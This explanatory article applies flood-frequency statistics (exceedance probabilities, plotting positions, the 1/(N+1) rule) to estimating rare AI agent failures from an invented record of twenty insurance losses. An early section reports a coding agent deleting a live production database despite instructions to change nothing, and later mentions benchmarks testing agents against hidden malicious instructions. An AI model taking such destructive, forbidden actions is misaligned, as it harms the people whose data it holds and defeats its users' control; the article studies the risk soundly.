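# Estimating the rate of rare AI failures from a short record of incidents

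## What is being estimated when the failure in question has never happened?

Frequency analysis is the branch of statistics that estimates how often events of a given size occur, usually from a record too short to contain the largest of them. Engineers developed it for rivers, and *Statistical Treatment of Floods* (Kottegoda, 1980) credits Fuller (1914) with first applying it to floods. A dam builder may have forty annual peak flows on record and must still design for a flood larger than any of them. *Frequency Analysis of Extreme Events* (Stedinger, Vogel and Foufoula-Georgiou, 1993) calls the subject "an information problem". If the record were long enough and the river never changed, hydrologists could read the frequencies directly from the data. In practice they have between 10 and 100 observations, from which they estimate the flood that has a 1-in-100 chance of occurring in a year.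 For dam spillways they sometimes want the 1-in-10,000 flood.

AI failures pose the same problem. Most of the systems have been in wide use for only a few years, so their incident records are short. Insurers and regulators often care most about a failure worse than any on record.

### An invented record of twenty incidents

The record below is invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose an insurer covers companies that use AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. Over 2.5 years it collects 20 incidents in which an agent deleted or corrupted data that it should have left alone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists a real case of this kind, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The insurer has a loss figure for each incident,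 given here in thousands of dollars and sorted from largest to smallest.

| Rank | Loss ($ thousand) | Rank | Loss ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 11 | 125 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 12 | 105 |
| 3 | 760 | 13 | 88 |
| 4 | 520 | 14 | 72 |
| 5 | 410 | 15 | 60 |
| 6 | 330 | 16 | 48 |
| 7 | 270 | 17 | 37 |
| 8 | 220 | 18 | 27 |
| 9 | 180 | 19 | 18 |
| 10 | 150 | 20 | 9 |

"Loss" here means the harm from an incident beyond any that would have occurred without the agent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, calls this incremental loss and distinguishes it from the total value that a business activity puts at risk.

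The simplest estimate of how often a loss passes some threshold is the plain frequency, which is the number of incidents above the threshold divided by N, the number of incidents in the record. Four of the twenty incidents cost more than $500,000, which gives 20%, and two cost more than $1 million, which gives 10%. None cost more than $2.4 million, and the method fails above that level because it gives the same estimate, zero, for a loss of $2.5 million as for one of $2.5 billion.

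A failure can have a real chance of happening even if it has never been observed. Suppose we remove the largest of the twenty incidents, a $2.4 million loss. The largest remaining loss is $1.1 million, so an estimate based only on observed frequency would be zero for a $2.4 million loss, even though one happened. The same error occurs before any loss larger than all earlier ones, which is the kind of loss for which people would use this estimate.

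River records give a more extreme example. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the manual for US federal agencies, plots the yearly peak flows of Plum Creek in Colorado. The creek reached 154,000 cubic feet per second in June 1965, and the second-highest peak in the gauge record is 4,430. Without 1965 in the record, the plain frequency of any flood above 4,430 would be zero, even though one about 35 times that size occurred.

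An estimate of zero is also misleading when it is used to predict failures in a deployment. The expected number of failures is the probability per use times the number of uses, so an estimate of zero implies that a thousandfold growth in use adds no risk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, a range where sampling outputs and counting them is computationally infeasible. Even for the most frequent of these, at 1 in 100,000 per query, a test of 1,000 independent queries has a 99% chance of missing the output. A deployment of 100,000 queries has about a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and a deployment of a million will produce it about ten times on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from this mismatch between the size of evaluations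 and the size of deployments, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise predicts that events developers never saw will become prominent in public use.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same caution in its labels. It sorts types of AI incident into phases, as epidemiologists do with outbreaks, and calls the phase for a harm with no recorded case "No Evidenced Occurrence". The label means only that there is no evidence of the harm, which may have occurred without being detected or reported.

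Still, we can learn something from twenty incidents that each cost $2.4 million or less. If half of all such incidents cost more than that, the chance of twenty in a row staying at or below it would be about one in a million. The true share is therefore very unlikely to be as high as a half, and the task is to find a share above zero that the record can support.

### The terms

An *exceedance* is an event whose severity is above a stated threshold. The invented record has two exceedances at a threshold of $1 million. The *exceedance probability* is the chance that a single new event is above the threshold. The plain frequency is one estimate of this probability, but a poor one near the top of the record. Flood manuals define the probability over a given period, usually one year (England and colleagues). The chance per event and the chance per year are the same for a river with one recorded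 maximum per year, but they differ for incidents that happen several times a year.

When a record is sorted from largest to smallest, the value at each rank is called an *order statistic*. The value at rank 1, $2.4 million, is the *observed maximum*. Ranks depend only on the order of the losses, so if the worst incident had cost $24 million, every rank would be the same. Methods that use only ranks therefore need no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, but they can't estimate how far a new maximum will exceed the old one.

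The *return period* is one divided by the exceedance probability. A 10% chance per incident gives a return period of 10 incidents, and a 1% chance per year gives the "100-year flood". Stedinger and colleagues give two correct interpretations of a T-year flood. The expected number of floods above that level in T years is exactly one, provided that the distribution does not change. If floods in different years are independent, the average wait until the first is T years. For T above about 25, the chance that T years pass without any such flood is close to 37%, though people often take the term to mean that exactly one arrives every T years. Stedinger and colleagues suggest giving the odds for a single year instead. But yearly chances accumulate. England and colleagues calculate that a house with a 1% chance of flooding in any year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year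 mortgage.

*Exposure* is the amount of use during which failures could have occurred, measured in queries, hours, miles or another unit. (Insurers also use the word for the money at stake.) *R-BED* requires every rate or loss to be stated with its exposure unit and denominator. This is a good rule because a system with eight incidents could be very safe if it ran a billion times, or very dangerous if it ran a hundred times.

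*Exchangeability* is the assumption that past and future events could be reordered without changing their joint probability. The twenty losses and the next one are exchangeable if their order carries no information about the amounts, so that the next incident could just as well have been the third or the twelfth. The assumption would fail if companies gave their agents access to larger databases as the 2.5 years went on, because later losses would then tend to be larger. Hydrologists usually make a stronger assumption, which includes independence. Stedinger and colleagues consider that yearly flood maxima can generally be treated as independent draws from one distribution, but AI data often fit even the weaker assumption of exchangeability poorly.

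### Chance per incident and rate per year

"How likely is something worse than we have seen?" can refer to either the probability that the next incident will cost more than $2.4 million or the expected number of such incidents per year. The probability cannot exceed one, but the yearly rate can take any value from zero up.

For the chance that the next incident exceeds the observed maximum, exchangeability leads to 1/(N+1), here 1/21 or about 4.8%. Take that figure on trust for now. The yearly rate then follows from a relation that Stedinger and colleagues give for records that contain every flood above some level, and not only the largest of each year:

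yearly rate of exceedances = events per year × exceedance probability per event

The invented record has 20 incidents in 2.5 years, or 8 a year. Each future incident has a 1/21 chance of being worse than the worst so far, so the insurer should expect about 0.38 such incidents a year (8 × 1/21). That is a return period of 21 incidents, or about 2.6 years.

A rate of 0.38 a year gives about a 32% chance of at least one such loss in a given year, which is lower than 38% because some years may have two. If we divide the year into m short slices, each has a probability of 0.38/m of containing an exceedance. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − 0.38/m)^m, which approaches e^(−0.38), or about 0.68, as the slices shrink. That leaves about a 32% chance of at least one exceedance. This calculation assumes that incidents arrive independently and at a steady rate. It also treats 1/21 as the known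 chance, when it is only an estimate, and this makes 32% slightly too high. The rate and the chance are closer for rarer events. A rate of 0.05 a year gives a 4.9% chance, and Stedinger and colleagues treat the two as essentially equal for return periods above ten years.

Someone who takes "about 5%" for the annual risk would therefore be wrong by a factor of more than six. The yearly rate and the chance per incident can also change separately. If companies use twice as many agents and nothing else changes, the insurer will see 16 incidents a year and the rate of very large losses will double to 0.76, while the chance per incident stays at 1/21. If safeguards instead halve the number of incidents to four a year, but the share above $2.4 million doubles to 2/21 because agents now handle more valuable data, the yearly rate stays at 0.38. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how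 insurance for AI agents might work, reports signs of this second pattern in public data, where incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising.

The figure of 8 a year also depends on how much the companies used their agents during those 2.5 years. Calendar time is a good proxy for exposure only while use stays steady.

### Lists of incidents and sets of trials

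The insurer could convert its estimate to a rate per year because it knew how long it had been collecting, but it had no rate per use because nobody recorded the sessions in which an agent did its work and left the data intact. Most public data on AI failures have the same gap. The registry of Kumar and colleagues contains 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026, with no count of the deployments behind them. Of those records, 184 (38%) involve harm to a real party. That share depends mostly on how many of the records are demonstrations by security researchers, which rarely hurt anyone, so it does not estimate the chance that an agent does harm, or even that a failing agent does.

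An uncorrected count of incidents can change for any of three reasons, which the count alone can't separate. Abraham and colleagues list them as the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, the scale of use, and people's readiness to notice and report. They identify self-driving cars as an exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has figures for the miles driven autonomously, so it is possible to calculate collisions per mile.

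Real records may also lack the loss figures included in the invented one. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few of their sources gave any. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed to investors, but its data contain no costs. N also depends on how an incident is defined. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out, the AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts both alleged harms and near harms, whereas the monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, puts events that could plausibly lead to an incident in a separate class of hazards. Counting near misses makes N larger and the share of severe events smaller, even if the same events occurred.

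In a test set, the number of trials is known exactly, so dividing failures by trials gives a failure rate per trial. AgentDojo, a benchmark that checks whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, has 629 security cases, and the similar InjecAgent has 1,054. But each trial is often recorded only as a pass or a fail. Without the sizes of the failures, we can't rank them, identify the largest, or judge whether the next one would cost a thousand dollars or a million.

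If we treat each of the twenty incidents as a trial and count those that cost more than $1 million as failures, the record becomes 2 failures in 20 trials, and the usual statistics for proportions apply. Because each trial is an incident that has already occurred, these statistics estimate the probability of failure per incident. Converting that to a probability per use requires a figure for exposure.

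## Why divide by N+1, and what does the answer mean?

The twenty recorded losses and the next one make 21 values. If no two are equal, exactly one is the largest, and if the losses are also exchangeable, each has a 1/21 chance of being the largest. The next loss exceeds the recorded maximum exactly when it is the largest of the 21, so the chance of that is 1/21. For a record of N events, the same reasoning gives 1/(N+1).

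The plain frequency divides by N because it is based on a ranking of only the N past events, none of which can exceed the observed maximum. Dividing by N+1 includes the next event in the ranking, which could exceed that maximum.

The argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any shape of loss distribution. It also doesn't need the losses to be independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the example of random draws without replacement from a finite set. The draws are dependent because each one changes what is left for the next, but every order is equally likely.

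The same reasoning applies to the lower ranks. The twenty losses divide the scale into 21 gaps, and the next loss has a 1/21 chance of landing in each, whether it is the narrow gap between $9,000 and $18,000 or the open-ended one above $2.4 million. Eriksson (2025), in *An Equal-Probability Partition of the Sample Space*, admits that these equal chances look counterintuitive at first and derives them in three ways. A new event therefore exceeds the m-th largest of N recorded values with probability m/(N+1), so the chance of a loss above the second-largest, $1.1 million, is 2/21. Makkonen, Pajari and Tikanmäki (2013), in *Closure to "Problems in the extreme value analysis"*, prove this general result with calculus and check it by simulation. In each of 10,000 trials, they ranked nine random values and drew a tenth to see where it fell, and the frequencies matched the formula.

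### How far the true probability can be from 1/21

The figure of 1/21 is an average over all the records the insurer might have collected. In some of them, the worst of the twenty losses would be so large that hardly any later loss would exceed it, and in others it would be ordinary. The true probability that a later loss exceeds the worst one recorded therefore differs from record to record, and the insurer can't tell which kind of record it has.

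If the incidents are independent, we can calculate how much it varies. Call the true probability q, choose any number x between 0 and 1, and find the loss that a single incident exceeds with probability x. Then q is greater than x exactly when the observed maximum lies below that loss, which requires all N incidents to lie below it. Each does so with probability 1 − x, so

chance that q is greater than x = (1 − x)^N

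This distribution is called Beta(1, N). Its mean is 1/(N+1), which agrees with the symmetry argument, and its shape does not depend on how the losses are distributed. The table gives its main values for N = 20, with the corresponding return periods at the insurer's rate of eight incidents a year.

| | True exceedance probability | Return period in incidents | Return period in years |
|---|---|---|---|
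| 5% point | 0.0026 | 390 | 49 |
| Median | 0.034 | 29 | 3.7 |
| Mean | 0.048 | 21 | 2.6 |
| 95% point | 0.139 | 7 | 0.9 |

The 95% point is 54 times the 5% point. An insurer that treats 1/21 as its true risk could be overstating the risk by a factor of 18 or understating it by a factor of three, and for one record in ten the error is outside that range. From twenty incidents, the insurer can't tell whether to expect a loss above $2.4 million every eleven months or every fifty years.

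A longer record doesn't reduce this ratio, because it still has only one largest value. Mackay and Jonathan show in *Sampling Properties and Empirical Estimates of Extreme Events* that the ratio for the largest observation approaches a limit of about 58 as N grows. With 1,000 incidents, the mean falls to about 0.001, but the range still runs from 0.00005 to 0.003.

The return period of 21 incidents is one divided by the average probability, which is different from the average return period. The average return period is infinite, because records with a tiny q have such enormous return periods, so Mackay and Jonathan prefer the median, which here is 29 incidents. Other writers prefer other formulas, and Erto and Lepore (2014), in *Plotting positions close to the exact unbiased solution*, cite several who reject Makkonen's view that N+1 is the only correct choice.

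### The chance over several future events

An insurer usually wants to know about the next year or the next contract period, which may contain many incidents. Suppose n more incidents will occur. Together with the record they make N+n exchangeable values, and each is equally likely to be the largest. Since n of them lie in the future, the chance that at least one future incident exceeds the observed maximum is

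n/(N+n)

For the next twenty incidents, this probability is 20/40, or one half. In general, by the time a record doubles in length, there is an even chance that a new incident has exceeded the earlier maximum.

It is tempting to calculate this from 1/21 directly. If each incident has a 1/21 chance of exceeding the maximum, the chance that at least one of twenty does so would seem to be 1 − (1 − 1/21)^20, which is 0.62. The mistake is to use 1/21 for all twenty incidents. Suppose the first new incident does not exceed the maximum. The record now has 21 incidents, so the chance for the second is 1/22, and if that one also stays below, the chance for the third is 1/23. The probability that all twenty stay below is therefore

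20/21 × 21/22 × 22/23 × … × 39/40

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 20/40.

The chance falls because of the spread in q. Twenty incidents have a 5% chance of producing at least one exceedance at the 5% point of the table and a 95% chance at the 95% point, which average to 50%. But if we first average the two probabilities, 0.0026 and 0.139, and then calculate the chance over twenty incidents, we get 77%. Exceedances bunch together in the cases where q is high, and using a single average q spreads them evenly over all cases. The expected number of exceedances is 20/21 either way, even though the chance of seeing any is only a half.

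The same correction applies to the yearly figure for the invented record. Treating 1/21 as the known chance for each incident gave about a 32% chance of a new maximum within a year. If exactly eight incidents occur in that year, the correct figure is 8/28, or 29%. The gap is small because eight is small compared with the twenty incidents already on record, and it widens for longer forecasts.

Wilks, in *Recurrence of Extreme Observations*, calculates how many further observations it will take to exceed the current maximum. The insurer has an even chance of seeing a new maximum within the next 20 incidents, but a 95% chance requires 380 incidents, 19 times the length of its record. At the present rate, that would take more than 47 years. Wilks also finds that the average wait for a new maximum is infinite, although the average wait for a loss above the current second-largest value is 20 incidents.

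### Counting future exceedances

Gumbel and von Schelling gave the full answer for any rank and any number of exceedances in *The Distribution of the Number of Exceedances* (1950). Holcombe (2025), in *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures*, credits them with the first test of this kind and notes that statisticians now call the distribution negative hypergeometric. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The probability that exactly k of n future events exceed the m-th largest of N past events is

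C(k+m−1, k) × C(N−m+n−k, n−k) / C(N+n, n)

The formula comes from counting arrangements. If we line up all N+n values by size and mark each as past or future, there are C(N+n, n) ways to place the marks, and exchangeability makes them equally likely. We need the arrangements with k future values above the m-th largest past value. The k future and m−1 past values above it can come in any order, which gives the first factor. The n−k future and N−m past values below it can also come in any order, which gives the second.

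For example, the insurer may want to know how many of next year's eight incidents will cost more than $1.1 million, its second-largest loss so far. Here N = 20, n = 8 and m = 2, and there are 3,108,105 possible arrangements. In 1,562,275 of them, no future loss is above $1.1 million, so the chance of no such loss is 50%. The chance of exactly one is 31%, of two 13%, and of three or more 6%. The expected number is mn/(N+1), or 0.76.

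In *The Theory of Exceedances*, a report for NASA, Rich (1968) applied the formula to wind at Cape Kennedy. The record held the strongest wind of each of the 17 years from 1950 to 1966, and the highest was 62 knots. The chance that four more years would pass without a stronger wind was 17/21, or 81%. Rich recommends the method where it matters only whether the wind passes a given strength, such as the strength that would blow over a rocket on its launch pad, since a stronger wind would do the same damage.

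### A threshold chosen before the record

In all these results, the threshold comes from the record itself. An insurer might instead have fixed one beforehand, for instance by buying reinsurance for losses above $3 million before the first incident. None of the twenty incidents has passed that threshold. An older formula, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, covers this case. It estimates the chance that the next incident will exceed the threshold as (s+1)/(N+2), where s is the number of incidents that have exceeded it so far. With none in twenty, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%, slightly less than 1/21.

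The difference comes from where the threshold lies. Laplace's rule assumes that, before any data, every exceedance probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This is the same as treating the threshold as one more random draw from the distribution of losses. The N past losses, the threshold and the next loss are then N+2 exchangeable values. The probability that the threshold is above all the past losses, as observed, is 1/(N+1). The probability that the next loss is the largest of the N+2 values and the threshold the second-largest is 1/((N+1)(N+2)). Dividing the second probability by the first gives 1/(N+2), the probability that the next loss exceeds the threshold given that no past loss did.

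When the threshold is the observed maximum, one of the twenty incidents sets it, leaving nineteen to compare with it. Laplace's rule with nineteen incidents and no exceedances gives 1/21, which matches 1/(N+1) for N = 20.

The symmetry argument, however, needs no prior belief about the exceedance probability, whereas Laplace's rule depends heavily on one. Laplace's rule gives 1/22 for a threshold of $3 million and also for a threshold of $3 billion, because the record contains no exceedance of either. Nobody who knows anything about the companies would believe both estimates.

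### Applying the result to one particular record

The symmetry argument shows only that, over many records, the next event exceeds the maximum one time in N+1. The insurer has already seen its losses, and the chance may not be 1/21 for a record whose worst loss is $2.4 million and whose second-worst is less than half that.

To use the figure after seeing the record, the insurer needs a further assumption, which the statistician Bruce Hill stated in 1968. It says that the next value is equally likely to fall in any of the N+1 intervals created by the recorded values, whatever those values are. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) calls this "a post-data assumption" because it applies once the data have been seen. It is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the distribution, but people often know something. The 1965 flood on Plum Creek was about 35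 times the next-largest on the gauge. Hill's assumption would still give a 1/(N+1) chance of an even larger flood the following year, though a hydrologist could fairly put the chance much lower. A higher chance would be fair for records in which the maximum is barely above the values below it, and the formula is right on average because these cases balance.

Statisticians have long argued about this step. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Harold Jeffreys proposed the simplest case in 1939, in which a third observation is equally likely to fall below the first two, between them or above them. Ronald Fisher objected that such statements make sense only as frequencies over imagined repetitions, not as degrees of belief about the case at hand. David Lane and William Sudderth later found that no ordinary probability model of an endless series of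 events gives equal chances to all the gaps after every possible record. Anyone who set betting odds by the rule could therefore accept bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss.

Datta and colleagues conclude that rank-based figures are sound as one-off statements but unreliable as inputs to further calculation. On this view, the insurer can use 1/21 to check a pricing model's output, but should be more hesitant to feed 1/21 into the model as though it were the known probability for this record.

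Their main subject is conformal prediction, a method that puts error margins around the output of a machine-learning model. It measures how far the model was off in N past cases and sets the margin so that the next error will fall inside it with a chosen probability. For a 95% margin it takes the error at rank 0.95 × (N+1), counting from the smallest and rounding up. The 1 counts the new case, which is ranked along with the old ones, just as the next loss is. With N = 20 the rank is 20, so a 95% upper limit on the insurer's next loss would be the observed maximum, $2.4 million. With 18 past cases the rank would be 19, which doesn't exist, so the method would give no finite limit. A 95% limit needs at least 19 cases and a 99% limit at least 99.

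### How much worse the next maximum could be

Since 1/21 comes from ranks alone, it can't be used to predict how far a new maximum will exceed $2.4 million. Suppose the chance that a large loss exceeds a given amount halves each time the amount doubles. Then one new maximum in ten would be more than ten times the old one, or above $24 million. If the chance instead falls by a factor of eight with each doubling, only one new maximum in a thousand would be that large. The symmetry argument gives 1/21 in both cases, but the insurer's expected costs would be very different.

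For any threshold above the record, the method can therefore give only an upper limit on the chance of exceeding it. Rich could say that the chance of avoiding a wind above 63 knots for four years was at least 81%, because that was the chance for 62 knots, but not how much higher it was.

A complete distribution for the next value requires a further assumption about how the chance is spread within each gap. *Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* (2026) spreads it evenly. This works because the paper deals with values between 0 and 1, so the top gap has an upper limit. A financial loss has no such limit, and the chance can't be spread evenly over an infinite gap.

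The usual alternative is to assume a type of distribution and fit it to the record. van Nooijen and Kolechkina (2012) tested this in *Estimates of Extremes in the Best of All Possible Worlds*. They fitted a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice for yearly maxima, to data from the Nile and used it to generate 1,000 artificial records of twenty values each. They then fitted the same type of distribution to each record and estimated the level that one value in 100, or one in 1,000, would exceed. The estimates were widely scattered even though the assumed type was correct. They thought it unlikely that anyone could accurately estimate a one-in-k level from fewer than k observations. For real incidents, the type of distribution is also uncertain, which can only make the estimates worse.

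### Ties on a coarse severity scale

The proof required that no two values be equal. Losses in dollars rarely tie, but many incident records grade severity on a scale with only a few levels. Suppose the insurer had used five levels, with level 5 for every loss above $1 million. The two worst incidents would both be at level 5, the observed maximum. No later incident could exceed that level, so the chance of an exceedance would be zero instead of 1/21. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when values can tie, 1/(N+1) is an upper limit on the chance of exceeding the maximum.

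The insurer would more likely ask for the chance of another incident at level 5. Two of the 21 gaps lie wholly above the $1 million boundary. The boundary falls inside a third gap, between the second-largest and third-largest losses, and nobody knows how much of that gap's 1/21 chance lies above the boundary. Hill's assumption therefore gives a range, from 2/21 to 3/21, or about 10% to 14%. Rich had the same problem at Cape Kennedy, where the instruments had recorded a peak of 53 knots in two different years. The safest estimate of the chance of four years below 53 knots was a range, from 0.228 to 0.304.

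*Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) extends Hill's approach to values known only to lie within a range. A severity level can reasonably be treated as such a range. The method assumes that the process producing the ranges is independent of the values themselves. An insurer would break that assumption by investigating its largest claims closely and assigning the rest to a level after a quick look.

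On a pass-or-fail test, the coarsest scale of all, the symmetry argument shows that the chance of seeing twenty passes followed by a failure is at most 1/21. This is easy to mistake for a limit on the chance that the next trial fails once the twenty passes have happened. A system that fails half of its independent trials will very rarely pass twenty in a row, but if it does, its chance of failing the next one is still a half. To draw a conclusion about the failure rate from a clean record, an evaluator needs either a prior belief, as in Laplace's rule, or a confidence bound.

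## Do other plotting-position formulas give a better answer?

A *plotting position* is the probability that an analyst assigns to a ranked observation, and m/(N+1) is only one formula for it. Rival formulas give the observed maximum a lower exceedance probability, and therefore a longer return period. Most of them have the same form. For the m-th largest of N values,

exceedance probability = (m − A) / (N + 1 − 2A)

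where A is a constant between 0 and 0.5. Erto and Lepore list the constants that different authors have proposed. Setting A to 0 gives m/(N+1), which engineers call the Weibull formula after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull. The table applies five formulas to the largest of the insurer's twenty losses, $2.4 million.

| Formula | A | Exceedance probability | Return period in incidents | Return period in years |
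|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0 | 0.048 | 21 | 2.6 |
| Median | about 0.31 | 0.034 | 29 | 3.7 |
| Cunnane | 0.4 | 0.030 | 34 | 4.2 |
| Gringorten | 0.44 | 0.028 | 36 | 4.5 |
| Hazen | 0.5 | 0.025 | 40 | 5.0 |

The formulas differ mainly at the ends of the record. For the second-largest loss, they give return periods that range only from 10.5 to 13.3 incidents, and for the tenth-largest, they all give an exceedance probability between 0.475 and 0.476.

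Statistical software has no standard plotting-position formula. Erto and Lepore note that MATLAB uses Hazen's formula by default, while the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends a version of the median. *Defining Sample Quantiles by the True Rank Probability* (Makkonen and Pajari, 2014) cites a count of twelve definitions in statistical packages. An insurer could therefore get a different return period for its worst loss by changing programs.

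### What each formula estimates

The true exceedance probability of the observed maximum varies between records, following a Beta(1, N) distribution. The Weibull formula gives the mean of this distribution, and the median formula gives its median.

Gringorten's and Cunnane's formulas come from a graphical method that engineers once used to estimate rare floods and winds. Engineers plotted each observation at its plotting position on probability paper, a kind of graph paper whose probability axis is stretched so that a particular type of distribution appears as a straight line. They then fitted a line through the points and extended it to rarer levels.

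For this purpose, the points should lie on the true line on average. The largest value in the record varies from sample to sample, so the formula should give it the exceedance probability of its average over many samples. That probability depends on the type of distribution. Gringorten derived a constant of 0.44 for the Gumbel distribution, and Gunnar Blom derived 3/8 for the normal distribution. Cunnane's 0.4 is a compromise for analysts who don't know the type.

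Hazen's formula is older and comes from a 1914 study of water storage. It divides the probability scale into N equal slices and puts each observation in the middle of its slice. The largest of twenty observations goes in the middle of the top 5%, which gives it an exceedance probability of 0.025.

### Why the averages disagree

Suppose there were only two kinds of record, equally common. The true exceedance probability of the observed maximum is 0.01 in one kind and 0.09 in the other. The average probability is 0.05, which corresponds to a return period of 20 events. But the two return periods are 100 and about 11 events, and their average is about 56. If we average the logarithms of the probabilities and convert back, we get 0.03, the square root of 0.01 × 0.09, which corresponds to a return period of about 33 events.

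All three calculations are correct. They differ because of Jensen's inequality, under which the average of an upward-curving function is at least as large as the function's value at the average input. The return period 1/q and −ln q both curve upward as functions of the probability q, so averaging either one makes the maximum look rarer than averaging q does.

The logarithm matters because a large value's position along the axis of Gumbel probability paper is almost exactly −ln q. An engineer who wants the top point to be in the right place on average is therefore in effect averaging −ln q.

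Gringorten's constant follows from this. On the standard Gumbel scale, the chance that one value stays below x is e^(−e^(−x)). The chance that N independent values all stay below x is that quantity to the power N:

e^(−N·e^(−x)) = e^(−e^(−(x − ln N)))

This is the same distribution moved up by ln N. The mean of a standard Gumbel distribution is Euler's constant, about 0.577, which is also the limit of the difference between 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N and ln N. The mean of the largest of N values is therefore ln N + 0.577. For large N, a single value exceeds that level with a probability close to

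e^(−(ln N + 0.577)) = e^(−0.577)/N ≈ 0.56/N

The general formula gives about (1 − A)/N for the largest value in a long record, so 1 − A is 0.56 and A is 0.44.

Cook and Harris (2013), in *The Gringorten estimator revisited*, point out that this constant is exact only for an infinitely long record, although engineers mostly use it on short ones. They derive a replacement accurate to within 1%. The correction is tiny for the largest of twenty values, where Gringorten's formula gives 0.0278 and the exact figure is 0.0277.

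Both kinds of average can be correct for the same events. For example, many towns might lie on identical rivers whose yearly floods follow a Gumbel distribution, and each might build a wall exactly as high as its largest flood in twenty years. Floods would overtop about one wall in 21 the next year, yet the average wall height would be the level of a 36-year flood. Towns that happened to have twenty mild years would build low walls, and these would fail often enough to raise the overall failure rate more than the high walls elsewhere lower it.

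### The dispute over the "correct" formula

Makkonen (2006), in *Plotting positions in extreme value analysis*, argued that only m/(N+1) is correct for estimating return periods. This formula gives much shorter return periods than the other common methods, so Makkonen called for new estimates of many weather risks and for changes to building codes. In *Bringing closure to the plotting position controversy*, Makkonen (2008) made the stronger claim that m/(N+1) is the probability itself rather than an estimate of it, whatever the distribution and the application, and that engineers should abandon every other formula. In *Problems in the extreme value analysis*, Makkonen argued that engineers underestimate disaster risk partly because they use incorrect formulas.

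Cook (2011) made "the diametrically opposite case" (abstract) in *Comments on "Plotting Positions in Extreme Value Analysis"*. Cook focused on sampling error, the variation from one record to the next, and argued that formulas designed for particular distributions had made estimates more accurate over half a century and that the building codes needed no change.

Makkonen (2011), in *Reply to Comments on "Plotting positions in extreme value analysis"*, answered that an exact probability has no sampling error, so Cook's main arguments fail. Two years later, Makkonen and colleagues explained this by separating two probabilities. A new value always has an m/(N+1) chance of staying at or below the m-th smallest value of a record that nobody has yet drawn. Its chance of staying at or below the particular number observed, such as $2.4 million, varies between records, and they agree that nobody knows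 this chance for the record in hand.

That concession removes much of the disagreement. Makkonen is right when the insurer has yet to collect its record, but Cook is right once it has. Makkonen and Pajari compare their probability to the 1/2 chance of heads on a coin toss. That comparison holds for the rank, but the dollar figure is more like a coin whose bias the insurer doesn't know.

Researchers still disagree about which formula to use when fitting a line. In 2013, Fuglem, Parr and Jordaan concluded from simulations that formulas designed for a particular distribution fit the true distribution better than the Weibull formula. Makkonen, Pajari and Tikanmäki (2013), in *Discussion on "Plotting positions for fitting distributions and extreme value analysis"*, reported simulations with the opposite result and called the other team's criteria inappropriate.

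### How simulations can favour either side

In one experiment that gives both results, Makkonen and Pajari drew two values from a Gumbel distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, plotted them and drew a line through them. They repeated this 50,000 times. The lines implied an average standard deviation of 2.79 with Weibull positions and 1.89 with Gringorten positions, so Gringorten's formula is clearly better on this measure.

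This happens because Weibull positions put the highest and lowest points too close together on the probability axis. The same spread in the data then covers a shorter distance along the axis, so the line is too steep. When the engineer extends it, the level for a given return period tends to be too high or, equivalently, the return period for a given level tends to be too short. Makkonen took this pattern as a warning about building codes.

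Makkonen and Pajari reject the measure. They argue that an engineer has one record and one line, not the average of thousands of lines. They add that even the ordinary estimate of a standard deviation is biased in this sense. They propose drawing a third value and checking whether the fitted line puts it in the lowest, middle or highest third of the probability scale. A good method should put a third of the new values in each. The Weibull formula did so almost exactly, but Gringorten's did not.

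But this test could hardly have come out differently. With only two points, the line passes through both, so Weibull positions put the boundaries between the thirds exactly at the two observed values. By symmetry, the next value is equally likely to fall in each third. Makkonen and Pajari also cite simulations with four types of distribution in which the Weibull formula again did best on this criterion. But with twenty values, the top interval would cover every exceedance probability below 1/21. The test doesn't measure how accurately a formula locates the one-in-1,000 level within that interval, even though engineers often fit a line for that purpose.

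Erto and Lepore scored the formulas in both ways. They drew 10,000 samples each of 5, 10 and 30 values from Gumbel and normal distributions and fitted a line to each sample. They then measured the error in the estimated level for a given return period and the error in the estimated probability for a given level. The table shows the average squared errors for Gumbel samples of ten, with errors in the level measured in units of the distribution's scale.

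| Method | Squared error in the level | Squared error in the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.448 | 0.011 |
| Cunnane | 0.335 | 0.012 |
| Gringorten | 0.328 | 0.012 |
| Hazen | 0.321 | 0.012 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.270 | 0.012 |

For every sample size and both distributions, the Weibull formula had the largest error in the level and the smallest, or tied for smallest, error in the probability. Its error in the probability was only slightly smaller than those of the other formulas, but its error in the level was much larger when samples were small. That gap shrank as the samples grew.

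Maximum likelihood, the last row, needs no plotting positions. It fits the distribution that makes the observed data most probable, and for Gumbel samples it estimated the level better than any of the plotting formulas. An insurer estimating the size of a one-in-100 loss would therefore do better to use maximum likelihood than to look for the best value of A, provided that it can justify its choice of distribution type.

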